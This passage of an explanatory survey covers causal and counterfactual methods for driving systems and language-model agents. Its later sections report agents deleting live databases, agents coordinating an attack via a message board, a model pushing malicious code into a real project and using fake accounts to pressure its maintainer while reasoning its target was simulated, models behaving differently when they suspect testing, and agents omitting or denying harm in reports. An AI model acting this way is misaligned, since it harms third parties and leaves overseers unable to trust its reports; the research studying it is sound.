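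The other answer gives causes outside the self-driving car. CEMA describes every vehicle by yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates" or "slower than us", and fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from them. Suppose the car in front slows down in 60 of the 100 futures, and the self-driving car changes lanes in 54 of those 60 but in only 4 of the other 40. Slowing down then gets a large weight. If a car two lanes away brakes in half the futures, but lane changes are equally common with and without its braking, that braking gets a weight near zero.

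For this second answer, CEMA rewinds further, to before the car's previous action, and calculates separate weights for the time before the lane change and the time from its start onward. Without this split, an event that first encouraged the lane change and later discouraged it could appear to have no effect. In the example, the other car's cutting in mattered before the lane change, and its slowing down mattered once the lane change began.

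The ranking follows a psychological theory that people pick as the cause whatever correlates most strongly with the outcome across the alternatives they imagine. Correlation is better evidence of causation here than in recorded traffic, because the program draws the other cars' destinations and routes at random. In recorded traffic it would be weak evidence, since rain or a red light can slow everyone at once. Features from after the lane change begins still need care, since another driver might be reacting to it. The weights also describe what tends to produce a lane change in scenes like this one, which may differ from what produced this particular lane change.

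Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenes for which experts had already explained the car's behaviour, and the main causes it identified matched the experts'. CEMA still ranked the same causes highest when the researchers put 20 vehicles into the first scene, which gave 180 features, nearly all of them irrelevant. A handful of simulated futures was enough to find these causes, and making the predictions about other drivers much vaguer changed little. However, the simulations used IGP2, the same planning program that was driving the car. An investigator who had to guess how the planner worked might get worse results.

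They also ran two surveys. In the first, 54 people watched animations of the scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. The human explanations scored 0.16 lower on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant. When CEMA's explanations were not labelled as such, the gap was 0.22, which was significant. People who had read the explanations trusted self-driving cars about a tenth of a point more than people who had not, but trust stayed low.

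Some of this distrust may be reasonable. When a passenger asks why the car didn't stop to give way at a junction, CEMA answers that stopping would have increased the time to the goal. This accurately describes the planner's priorities, but several participants said they would prefer a more cautious car. The surveys measured how good people thought the explanations were, but not whether people could predict the car's behaviour afterward, so they can't show that anybody understood it better.

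CEMA requires the weights a planner gives to safety, speed and so on, which are unknown for human drivers. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) estimates them from a single action. The method simulates the driver's other possible actions at that moment and finds the weights under which the actual choice looks best. It then plans for that driver twice, once in the original scene and once in a copy where, for example, another car did not overtake. If the two plans differ by more than a set threshold, the overtaking caused the driver's action, and the weights suggest the motive, such as a wish to stay safe.

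They tested the method on 115 scenes from recordings of German motorways, where it did better than their earlier method. The correct answers came from a rule rather than from the drivers. The rule counted two cars close together in one lane as influencing each other, and the unrelated vehicles in the scene as influencing nobody. The method is a but-for test, so if two cars braked and either alone would have made the driver slow down, it would find that neither caused the slowdown, whereas CEMA could give weight to both.

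### A language model that questions the simulator

CEMA makes the same comparisons whatever the passenger asks. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses which alternatives to try. AXIS gives the model a text description of the scene, the user's question and four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, change how one acts from a chosen moment onward, or look up what one was doing at a given time. The simulator runs each command and returns the result as text, and the model drafts an explanation. This repeats for up to ten rounds, or until the model indicates that it has enough information, which took about five rounds on average.

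DeepSeek-R1's output for the lane-change scene included the results of two such tests. The self-driving car stayed in its lane when the simulator prevented the other car's manoeuvre, and also when it removed the other car entirely. Anyone with the simulator can repeat these but-for tests, which is an advantage over an explanation that the model made up from the description.

The researchers used ten scenes with up to five vehicles, including two in which another driver behaved irrationally and three with hidden vehicles. They compared each language model's explanations with and without access to the simulator. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5, which scored how well each explanation agreed with one written by an expert. It also had to use the explanation to pick the car's destination and its next action from four options each. The first number in each cell is for the model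 alone, and the second is for the same model with the simulator:

| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Destination right (%) | Next action right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50 → 73 | 59 → 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45 → 64 | 27 → 64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55 → 68 | 59 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50 → 50 | 59 → 50 |

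Without an explanation, the judge got 56% of the destinations and 53% of the next actions right. So explanations from the language models alone mostly didn't help it predict the destination. Access to the simulator improved the destination predictions for four of the five models. It improved the next-action predictions for two models and made them worse for three. The standard errors are around ten percentage points, so most of the individual changes could be chance.

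The correctness scores rose for every model, but part of the rise comes from how the researchers chose the explanations. For AXIS, they reported the explanation from the round that the judge had scored highest for quality and correctness, while the model alone had only one attempt. A fair test would score the final explanation, since a passenger has no judge to pick the best one.

The choice of questions matters. DeepSeek-V3 made less use of the commands that remove a vehicle or change its behaviour, and its AXIS explanations had the lowest correctness score. Llama tended to run too many rounds. Around the seventh, it would remove a vehicle it hadn't yet tested and base its whole explanation on the result. Newer language models may be better at this. Gyevnár and colleagues accept that a language model is a biased judge and plan a study with people. The model they used gave lower scores to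 explanations that left out exact times and distances, although most passengers wouldn't want those details.

### Why methods for classifiers fail on a moving car

Passengers mostly ask about sensible decisions, while engineers care more about crashes. Researchers at King's College London and Rice University have applied the theory of actual causes directly to crashes. Their test system is a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. The obstacles are the factors, and the crash is the outcome.

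Elimelech and colleagues give three reasons why we can get wrong answers if we treat the scene like a picture and use the method that finds a small set of pixels sufficient for a label.

Among the inputs, an obstacle can be present or absent, but the track must have some shape, so it has no neutral value. Obstacle positions are also relative to the track, so changing its shape would move them all. The researchers therefore leave the track unchanged, and every explanation is of the crash on that particular track.

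A picture classifier also receives the whole picture at once, while a car detects its surroundings gradually as it drives. If the car never detected an obstacle beyond the point of the crash, that obstacle can't have contributed to the crash. A method that ignores this may blame obstacles that the car had not yet reached. But the researchers can't simply delete those obstacles from the scene, because if they remove something near the start, the car may get further and hit the later obstacles.

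Finally, it is harder to tell whether two crashes are the same outcome than whether two images get the same label, such as "cat". Suppose the car hits one obstacle, and after a second obstacle is removed, it hits a third. It crashes both times, but the two crashes may have different explanations. Comparing the car's exact paths would be too strict, because the smallest change in the scene alters the path slightly and no two runs would ever count as the same. Elimelech and colleagues treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. The user has to choose this criterion, and the choice may be much less obvious for a robot arm or a drone.

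They then looked for the smallest set of obstacles that reproduced each of 32 crashes. Checking every combination is certain to find it but, as with pixels, soon takes too many runs. Their faster method first removes obstacles at random 200 times to estimate each one's degree of responsibility. It then adds obstacles to an empty track, the most responsible first, until the crash returns, and finally drops any that turn out to be unnecessary. The table shows the median results:

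| Obstacles in the scene | Size of smallest explanation | Runs, every combination | Runs, guided by responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

With few obstacles, the 200 preliminary runs outnumber the runs they save. With 12 or more obstacles, they save more runs than they add, and the guided method still found an explanation of the smallest possible size every time. Without the final step of dropping unnecessary obstacles, it needed only about 207 runs, but the explanations were more than twice as large.

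### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

An engineer who knows which obstacles are enough to cause a crash does not yet know how to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. A car hits obstacle 6, and the other obstacles affect how it steers on the way there. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. If an engineer removed only obstacle 3, however, the car would still hit obstacle 6, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, although those two alone would not cause it.

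The first two sets are sufficient explanations, and obstacles 1 and 3 form a necessary one. A well-trained car rarely crashes, so engineers who want to study a crash need more examples of it. They can keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6, rearrange everything else, and run the car again to see which new scenes end the same way. Engineers who want to fix the problem need the necessary explanation, which shows what has to change.

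For a car, we can't safely work out the necessary explanations from the sufficient ones, so each kind needs its own search and simulation runs. With a rule like the bank's fraud check, we could find the necessary explanations by taking at least one factor from each sufficient one. If we did the same for the car, we would expect removing obstacle 5 alone to prevent the crash too, at least if there are no other sufficient sets. That could be wrong, because an extra obstacle can prevent a crash by making the car steer away earlier, so removing one can cause a crash that did not happen before.

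Under this definition, a failure is "avoided" if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if it misses obstacle 6 and then hits obstacle 9. A scene repaired using a necessary explanation therefore still needs a check that the car reaches the end of the track.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their search for necessary explanations in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more detailed MetaDrive. They used twelve kinds of track in the first and three in the second, with 100 crashes on each kind. The scenes had 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car detected before it crashed. The obstacle it hit had to stay where it was, because "take away the thing the car ran into" is a correct explanation that helps nobody. Their method estimates responsibility from 50 random removals and then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes. Exhaustive search tries single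 obstacles, then pairs, and so on, and stops at the first set that works. These are some of the results:

| Track | Obstacles | Runs, exhaustive | Runs, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, sine-shaped, short and narrow | 15 | 442 | 161 |
| LiteRacer, sine-shaped, short and narrow | 19 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, long and wide | 19 | 402 | 161 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 15 | 284 | 255 |
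| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 | 324 |

The guided search needed fewer runs in every setting, but the reduction ranged from about 5% to over 75%. It was smallest in MetaDrive, the more realistic of the two simulators, where the ranking saved only slightly more runs than it took to produce. In LiteRacer, 400 runs on the first of these tracks took about 11 minutes, so cutting 442 runs to 161 saves perhaps eight minutes. The same reduction would matter more in a simulator where each run takes an hour.

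One reason the ranking can be poor is that it considers only the removal of obstacles. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the collision, so all five had the maximum responsibility of 1 and the ranking could not separate them. In their paper on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues move obstacles instead. If the smallest successful change that involves an obstacle is a distance d from the original scene, its responsibility is

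1/(1 + d)

In that crash, obstacle 8 scored 0.90, so a change of only about 0.11 was enough, on a track 1 unit wide and 1 unit long. Obstacle 0 scored 0.36, a distance of about 1.8. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 had the three highest scores and together were the only sufficient explanation. In scenes with 10 to 14 obstacles, finding sufficient explanations took fewer runs with this ranking than with the older one, often far fewer. This ranking is also more realistic, since a parked van is more likely to be half a metre further left than to disappear.

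### Finding a similar scene without the crash

A necessary explanation identifies which obstacles to change but not where to put them. To work that out, an engineer needs a counterfactual, a scene as similar as possible to the original in which the crash doesn't happen. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) describes DeCaF, a method that searches for one directly. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.) DeCaF runs many simulations, trains a model to predict whether an input will pass a test, and uses the model to look for a passing input near the failing one. It then runs each candidate in the simulator, because the model could be wrong.

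DeCaF's example is an automatic gearbox whose engine should stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute. In the failing case, the input is a 50-second record of throttle and brake, and the engine exceeds the limit within ten seconds. DeCaF's counterfactual changes the throttle at the start and again after about 36 seconds, and the brake after about 17 seconds. DeCaF also gives the engineer a general rule, part of which is to keep the throttle at or below 54.5 for the first seven seconds.

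DeCaF is meant to make minimal changes, but only the first of these three comes early enough to prevent the violation in the first ten seconds. The other two might prevent a later violation or have no effect. A pass in the simulator shows that the three changes work in combination, but the engineer would have to undo them one at a time to find out which were needed.

Yaacov and colleagues avoid such extras by finding necessary explanations first. They spend a third of the simulation runs on that, and use the rest to move only the obstacles in one of those explanations. They compared this with DeCaF and with random changes to the whole scene, giving each method up to 400 runs. The table shows how far the counterfactuals were from the original scene, in cases where all three methods found one:

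| Track | Obstacles | Necessary explanation first | DeCaF | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, sine-shaped, short and narrow | 15 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| LiteRacer, sine-shaped, short and narrow | 19 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, long and narrow | 15 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 19 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

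The new method came closest in almost every setting, and the third row is a rare exception. The new method took about as long as random search, and DeCaF took longer. In LiteRacer, random search always found some way to avoid the crash, which suggests that those crashes are easy to avoid if large changes are allowed. MetaDrive was harder. On straight tracks with 19 obstacles and only 100 runs, the new method succeeded in 70% of cases, random search in 30% and DeCaF in 25%.

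DeCaF was at a disadvantage here. Its developers built it for signals such as throttle and brake, and it has to learn a model of the whole system from the runs it gets. With a few hundred runs and up to 19 obstacles, that model can't have been very good. The comparison shows that it helps to find out what matters before searching, at least for obstacles on a track, but it is little evidence of how the two would compare on a gearbox.

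All of these crash studies assume that the same scene always leads to the same run. The obstacles stand still, the car always starts the same way, and nothing random happens. If sensor noise made the car hit obstacle 6 in only seven out of ten runs of the same scene, one safe run without obstacles 1 and 3 would not prove that removing them prevented the crash. An engineer would have to run the scene many times with and without those obstacles and report the change in the probability of a crash.

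The researchers also assume that they can remove or move each obstacle without affecting the others. This is true of traffic cones, but if obstacle 3 were a cyclist, the van behind her would have driven differently without her, so the scene with only the cyclist missing might never occur. CEMA's simulated futures account for chance and the reactions of other drivers, but it only gives a ranking by correlation and doesn't guarantee that any particular change would have prevented the event. No method described here both accounts for these factors and provides that guarantee, and the results of those that use simulation are only as reliable as the simulator.

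### Hiding the cause from a driving model

Some newer driving systems write their own explanations using vision-language models, which take in video and produce text. Developers have trained some of these models to reason about counterfactuals before choosing an action, hoping that this teaches them what causes accidents. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested whether it does.

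They trained five small models on videos of accidents. Each model had to say whether there was an accident and whether its own car was involved, describe the scene, and decide whether to stop, slow down or keep going. One version of each model also had to write, before its decision, what would have had to be different for the accident not to happen. The researchers then edited the frames before the collision. They hid the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a piece of background, and counted how often the decision changed. These are the percentages for three of the models:

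| Model | Writes a counterfactual first | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | no | 40.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| InternVL2-2B | yes | 45.1 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | no | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | yes | 52.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | no | 43.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | yes | 50.8 | 51.9 | 51.3 |

A driver who was about to brake for a lorry should change her mind if the lorry disappears, but not if a tree does. People who took the same test as the models changed their decisions much more often when the cause was hidden than when something else was. The models changed theirs about equally often whatever the researchers hid. Neither writing a counterfactual first nor further training with rewards made them more selective.

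The rates are also very high. A model that changes its decision in over 40% of cases when a patch of background disappears may be reacting to the editing itself, or its answers may be unstable even without edits. Giving each model the identical video twice would show how often its decision changes anyway. If that also happens 40% of the time, the hidden objects hardly affected the decisions.

Writing counterfactuals did make the models drive more cautiously. On videos of normal driving with no accident, one version of Qwen chose to stop or slow down in 69% of cases when it wrote counterfactuals and in 25% when it did not. In a separate test on ordinary driving data, a model trained with counterfactuals moved sideways by 30 centimetres or more in 3% of cases, compared with 9% for one trained without them. Most recorded driving is in a straight line, so a model that rarely steers gets a good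 average score. Oh and Lee suggest this may explain why earlier studies found that counterfactual reasoning improved driving.

The models are small, with between one and seven billion parameters, and larger or more specialised ones might do better. But the result is a good reason to test a driving model's own explanation of its decision before accepting it. If the explanation is that the model braked for a cyclist, an engineer can remove the cyclist from a simulated copy of the scene and see whether the model still brakes.

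## How can the cause of a language-model agent's action be tested?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use, such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line, and acts on the results. Nearly everything that can influence the model's choices reaches it as text: the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the files it opens and the results of its earlier actions. Anyone who has that text can edit it and run the model again, as engineers rerun a crash in a driving simulator. But text is harder to change in a controlled way than a person's income or an obstacle on the road, and the same text doesn't always lead to the same action.

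### Changing a text

Texts have no natural measure of distance like the one between incomes, where 41 is closer to 40 than 52 is. Removing the first two words of "Do not delete the old files" reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A word also has no obvious neutral value. Deleting it may leave a sentence that no user would write, and any substitute adds a meaning of its own, as a black square does to a photograph.

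*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) leaves these choices to the person who wants the explanation. That person divides the prompt into words, sentences or whole documents. The method then masks some of these pieces with underscores, which mark where text was removed. A separate classifier gives the output a numerical score for one characteristic, such as negative sentiment. An explanation is a set of pieces that moves the score across a chosen threshold when masked, provided that no smaller part of the set would do the same.

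Because outputs vary, the method runs each version of the prompt several times and combines the scores. Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive. Removing the word "horrible" raised the average sentiment above zero, so that word explains the negative average. But many stories were still negative. If the goal had been to make very negative stories rare, rather than to make the average positive, the method would have given a different explanation or none.

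The search masks each piece in turn and keeps any that is an explanation by itself. It then tries combinations of the remaining pieces, smallest first, until it has found five explanations or 60 seconds have passed. In one test, two small models wrote articles to go with news headlines, and a classifier labelled each article as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For one headline, eight out of ten articles from each model leaned right. An explanation was any set of words whose masking brought the number of right-leaning articles below five.

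Ten runs are too few for some headlines. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time, and none of its 12 words makes any difference. For each word, there is a one-in-six chance that fewer than five of the ten new articles lean right. The search would have an 89% chance of reporting at least one irrelevant word as an explanation. For a headline with a rate of 80%, the chance for each word is below 1%. A user can catch most of these errors by retesting every explanation with new runs.

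### One run or many

Whether an agent would have acted otherwise can be a question about many runs or about one. Suppose an agent deletes a folder in 30% of runs under one instruction and in 10% under another. Switching instructions then changes the deletion rate by 20 percentage points. For a single run in which the agent deleted the folder under the first instruction, these rates give only a range for the chance that it would also have done so under the second. The agent would delete the folder under both instructions in at most 10% of all runs, and possibly in none, so that chance is between zero and one third, and more runs won't narrow the range.

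To test whether an instruction caused the agent's action in a particular run, we have to keep that run's random draws and change only the instruction. A developer who saved the draws that the model used to pick its words can do this, but the result depends on how the program turns draws into words. One program might delete a folder when a draw is below 0.3 under the first instruction and below 0.1 under the second, so a third of the deletions would have happened anyway. Another might delete it when a draw is below 0.3 under the first and above 0.9 under the second, so none would have. Both programs delete the folder in 30% of runs under the first instruction and 10% under the second. The developer would also need to know how websites and other people would have responded to the agent's new actions. The experiments below avoid these problems by comparing rates.

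### Rebuilding an incident without its suspected cause

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. According to the incident report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) treats such a report as a causal claim and tests it with an experiment. Its system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds the incident offline alongside a matched control, a copy that differs only in the suspected cause.

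In the rebuilt Replit incident, a user asks the agent to fix the search function of a demo application. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. For a model M, a harm h and a hazard H, the effect of the hazard is

τ<sub>M</sub> = P(h | do(H)) − P(h | do(¬H))

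Experimenters can measure a hazard's effect on an agent's behavior by subtracting the rate of harm when they leave the hazard out from the rate when they include it. Current models wiped live records in about half of the runs with a shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

ROGUE-AI uses language models to find reports, check them against better sources and build the tests, at an average cost of $3.28 each. When checked, 76 of the 253 incident records needed corrections and two conflicted with their sources. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to people. A deliberately reckless script must cause the harm in the rebuilt incident but not in the control. Ordinary code inspects the files and databases after each run to determine whether harm occurred.

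Wang and colleagues built 108 such tests from 96 incidents and ran five current models three times in each condition. These are the percentages of runs that ended in harm:

| Model | Rebuilt incident | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 0 |

The low rates of harm in the controls are less informative than they look, because if even a reckless script can't cause the harm there, an ordinary agent will hardly ever do so. An agent may run the tests just as often with the temporary database, where they do no harm. The comparison therefore shows that the shared database makes an ordinary action harmful, but not why the agent chose that action.

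Another experiment by Wang and colleagues does show a change in the agents' choices. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests began to coordinate on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and hundreds of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers recreated the first step with 70 agents, 35 of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for help on it. In the control, the file listed a read-only site instead, and none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

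### When the harm does not return

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 tests, but this figure includes older models and revised versions of the tests. The five current models alone caused the harm in 57 tests. Weaker models caused it in another 23 without any revision to the tests, which suggests that current models no longer make those mistakes. The harm occurred in another 16 after the researchers allowed more steps, restored a missing detail of the product or made similar changes.

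The last 12 rebuilt incidents never produced the harm. In seven of them, the original agent had deleted something or damaged a cloud system, and the reports describe the command that did the damage but little of what led up to it. In three others, the original agents had left their test environments, but the rebuilt task gave the agent no reason to leave. In the remaining two, an attacker had hidden instructions in text that the agent read, and the model in the rebuilt version recognised the trick and refused. These results don't prove that the original reports were wrong, because a rebuilt incident with no harm in 15 runs could still have a true rate as high as 20%.

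Successful tests have limits too. A different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The two sets of tests had similar rates of harm, but they agreed on whether the incident repeated in only six of the 11 cases. Few reports name the model involved, so a successful test shows that the suspected cause can produce the harm in today's agents. To establish that it did so in July 2025, we would need Replit's records, just as the customer with the blocked payment needed her bank's.

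### Why the agent took the harmful step

To find out what influenced the agents' choices, Wang and colleagues changed one element at a time in the scenarios that most often led to harm. The five models had caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs in these scenarios. When the researchers added a note after each tool result naming both the hazard and its consequence, such as that running the tests would drop the live database, harm fell to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of runs for the others. When the note named the hazard but not its consequence, the models still caused harm in 58% to 82% of runs.

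Any added note might make an agent more careful just by interrupting it. To test this, the experiment included a placebo, a neutral note of the same length that did not mention the hazard. With this note, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%, so it was the content of the warning that reduced harm.

They also looked for the causes of individual harmful runs. They cut 208 of these at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the text unchanged and five times with each of several single edits. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm, the margins of error did not overlap, and a neutral note in the same place did not have the same effect. A run can appear in several of the first seven rows:

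| Result of the edits | Runs |
|---|---|
| Less harm without the task's request for the step, or without its pressure | 63 |
| Less harm with a warning, whether early or late | 53 |
| Less harm when the user repeated the rule | 32 |
| Less harm without a third party's text (no attacker) | 21 |
| Less harm with an early warning only | 19 |
| Less harm without an attacker's text | 13 |
| Less harm with a late warning only | 6 |
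| At least one of these causes | 118 |
| Harm in at least four of five repeats, whatever the edit | 42 |
| Rare slip that the model seldom repeated | 14 |

The other 34 runs fit none of these descriptions. With five repeats on each side, even a drop from five harmful choices to one would leave the margins of error overlapping, so the test probably misses many weaker causes. The edits revealed a cause in 29 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 34 harmful runs, but in only 11 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49. In another 22 of those 49, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept taking the step even with a warning directly in front of it.

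Single edits are but-for tests, so they can also miss the causes of an overdetermined choice. For example, the user's request and a line in a file might each be enough to make an agent run the tests. Some of the 42 runs that no edit changed may be overdetermined. In 62 other runs, at least two edits each reduced the harm, so preventing it did not require removing every cause.

### Editing the agent's summary of its work

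In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

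UK AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of the exercise across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

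Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was at first unsure how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. Such a mistake would explain the attack, and this explanation can be tested. If the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, clear evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

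Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) carried out this test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its record with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and corrected words that wrongly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the exercise's authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. Then they let the model resume. Another program without internet access supplied realistic tool results, so nothing reached the outside world. In separate copies, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

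With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25. The model therefore did not simply ignore the summary, because a direct prohibition changed its actions even though evidence that was enough to change its answers had not.

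This is good evidence against the innocent explanation, though the researchers changed the evidence given to the model rather than its beliefs. A copy of the model that is answering a question may treat that evidence differently from a copy in the middle of a difficult task. The count of continued attacks also includes runs in which the model only prepared an attack. All these runs began with an attack already under way, so while they show what fails to stop an attack, they don't show what started it.

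The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026, which was the actual year. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have made the attack acceptable.

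Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task. On this view, the model's plan to attack affects what it says about its target, as well as the other way round. One result in particular supports this view. As the attacks continued, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in its summary. Yet another model, reviewing the new tool results, judged that they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and in favour of one in only one run. The researchers had no information about how Anthropic trained the model, so their explanation of the tendency's origin is more speculative.

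Anthropic had found something similar in September 2026, in a separate incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software while calling its surroundings a simulation. At one point in the record, adding signs of a real system made the model acknowledge that its target might be real more often, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. When a line in the latest tool result plainly stated that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

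The text's position may help explain why one plain line worked in Anthropic's reruns while 16 clarifications failed in the AISI experiment. In the reruns, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model immediately in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The 16 clarifications were part of a long summary, and the model could take many steps after reading it. The incidents also differed in other ways, so only an experiment that placed the same sentence at different points within one incident could settle this.

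### When the model suspects a test

All these reruns were simulations, and a model that detects this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that can bias the results. A model may attack more readily than in real use if it suspects that its surroundings are simulated, because it expects no victims, but it may hold back if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

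The second suspicion, that the scenario is a test of the model's conduct, makes it hard to compare models. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among newer Anthropic models, the figure was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The comparison therefore can't show whether better training or greater suspicion reduced the attempts.

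The first suspicion was most common in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the edited summaries. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of its simulated reruns of the AISI incident, so the suspicion can't easily explain why the attacks continued.

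An edit can also affect a model's action by making the scenario look like a test. A summary with 16 statements that a stranger is real, followed by a ban on attacking that stranger, might have this effect. Some of the explicit prohibition's effect could therefore have come from suspicion rather than from the prohibition itself. A better control would contain equally emphatic text on a different subject.

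According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagreed on whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. On the published evidence, AISI seems right not to credit training with the improvement.

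The problem has continued with later models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Such an estimate would require running the same scenarios at higher and lower levels of awareness.

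Researchers with access to a model's internals could try to change the awareness instead of the text. Goethals and colleagues describe work in which researchers alter a network's internal representation of an input to test what the model would have written. This is a causal intervention on a variable inside the model. It is only informative if the researchers know what that variable represents and change nothing else. They may also push the network into a state that no real text would produce. As of December 2026, identifying the right variable is still difficult. In September, Anthropic used one tool that describes internal activity in sentences but can produce false descriptions, and another that only scores single words. Together they gave weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. Outsiders who can only submit text to a model can't use these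 methods.

### The agent's own account

Asking an agent why it acted takes much less work than rebuilding an incident, but the answer is itself an output of the system under investigation. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna's in 18 of 49. These omissions were not necessarily lies, since an agent that never detected that its tests used the live database can't report wiping it. A user who relied on those messages would often not know there was any harm to explain. The researchers therefore did not count agents' accounts as evidence of what caused the harm.

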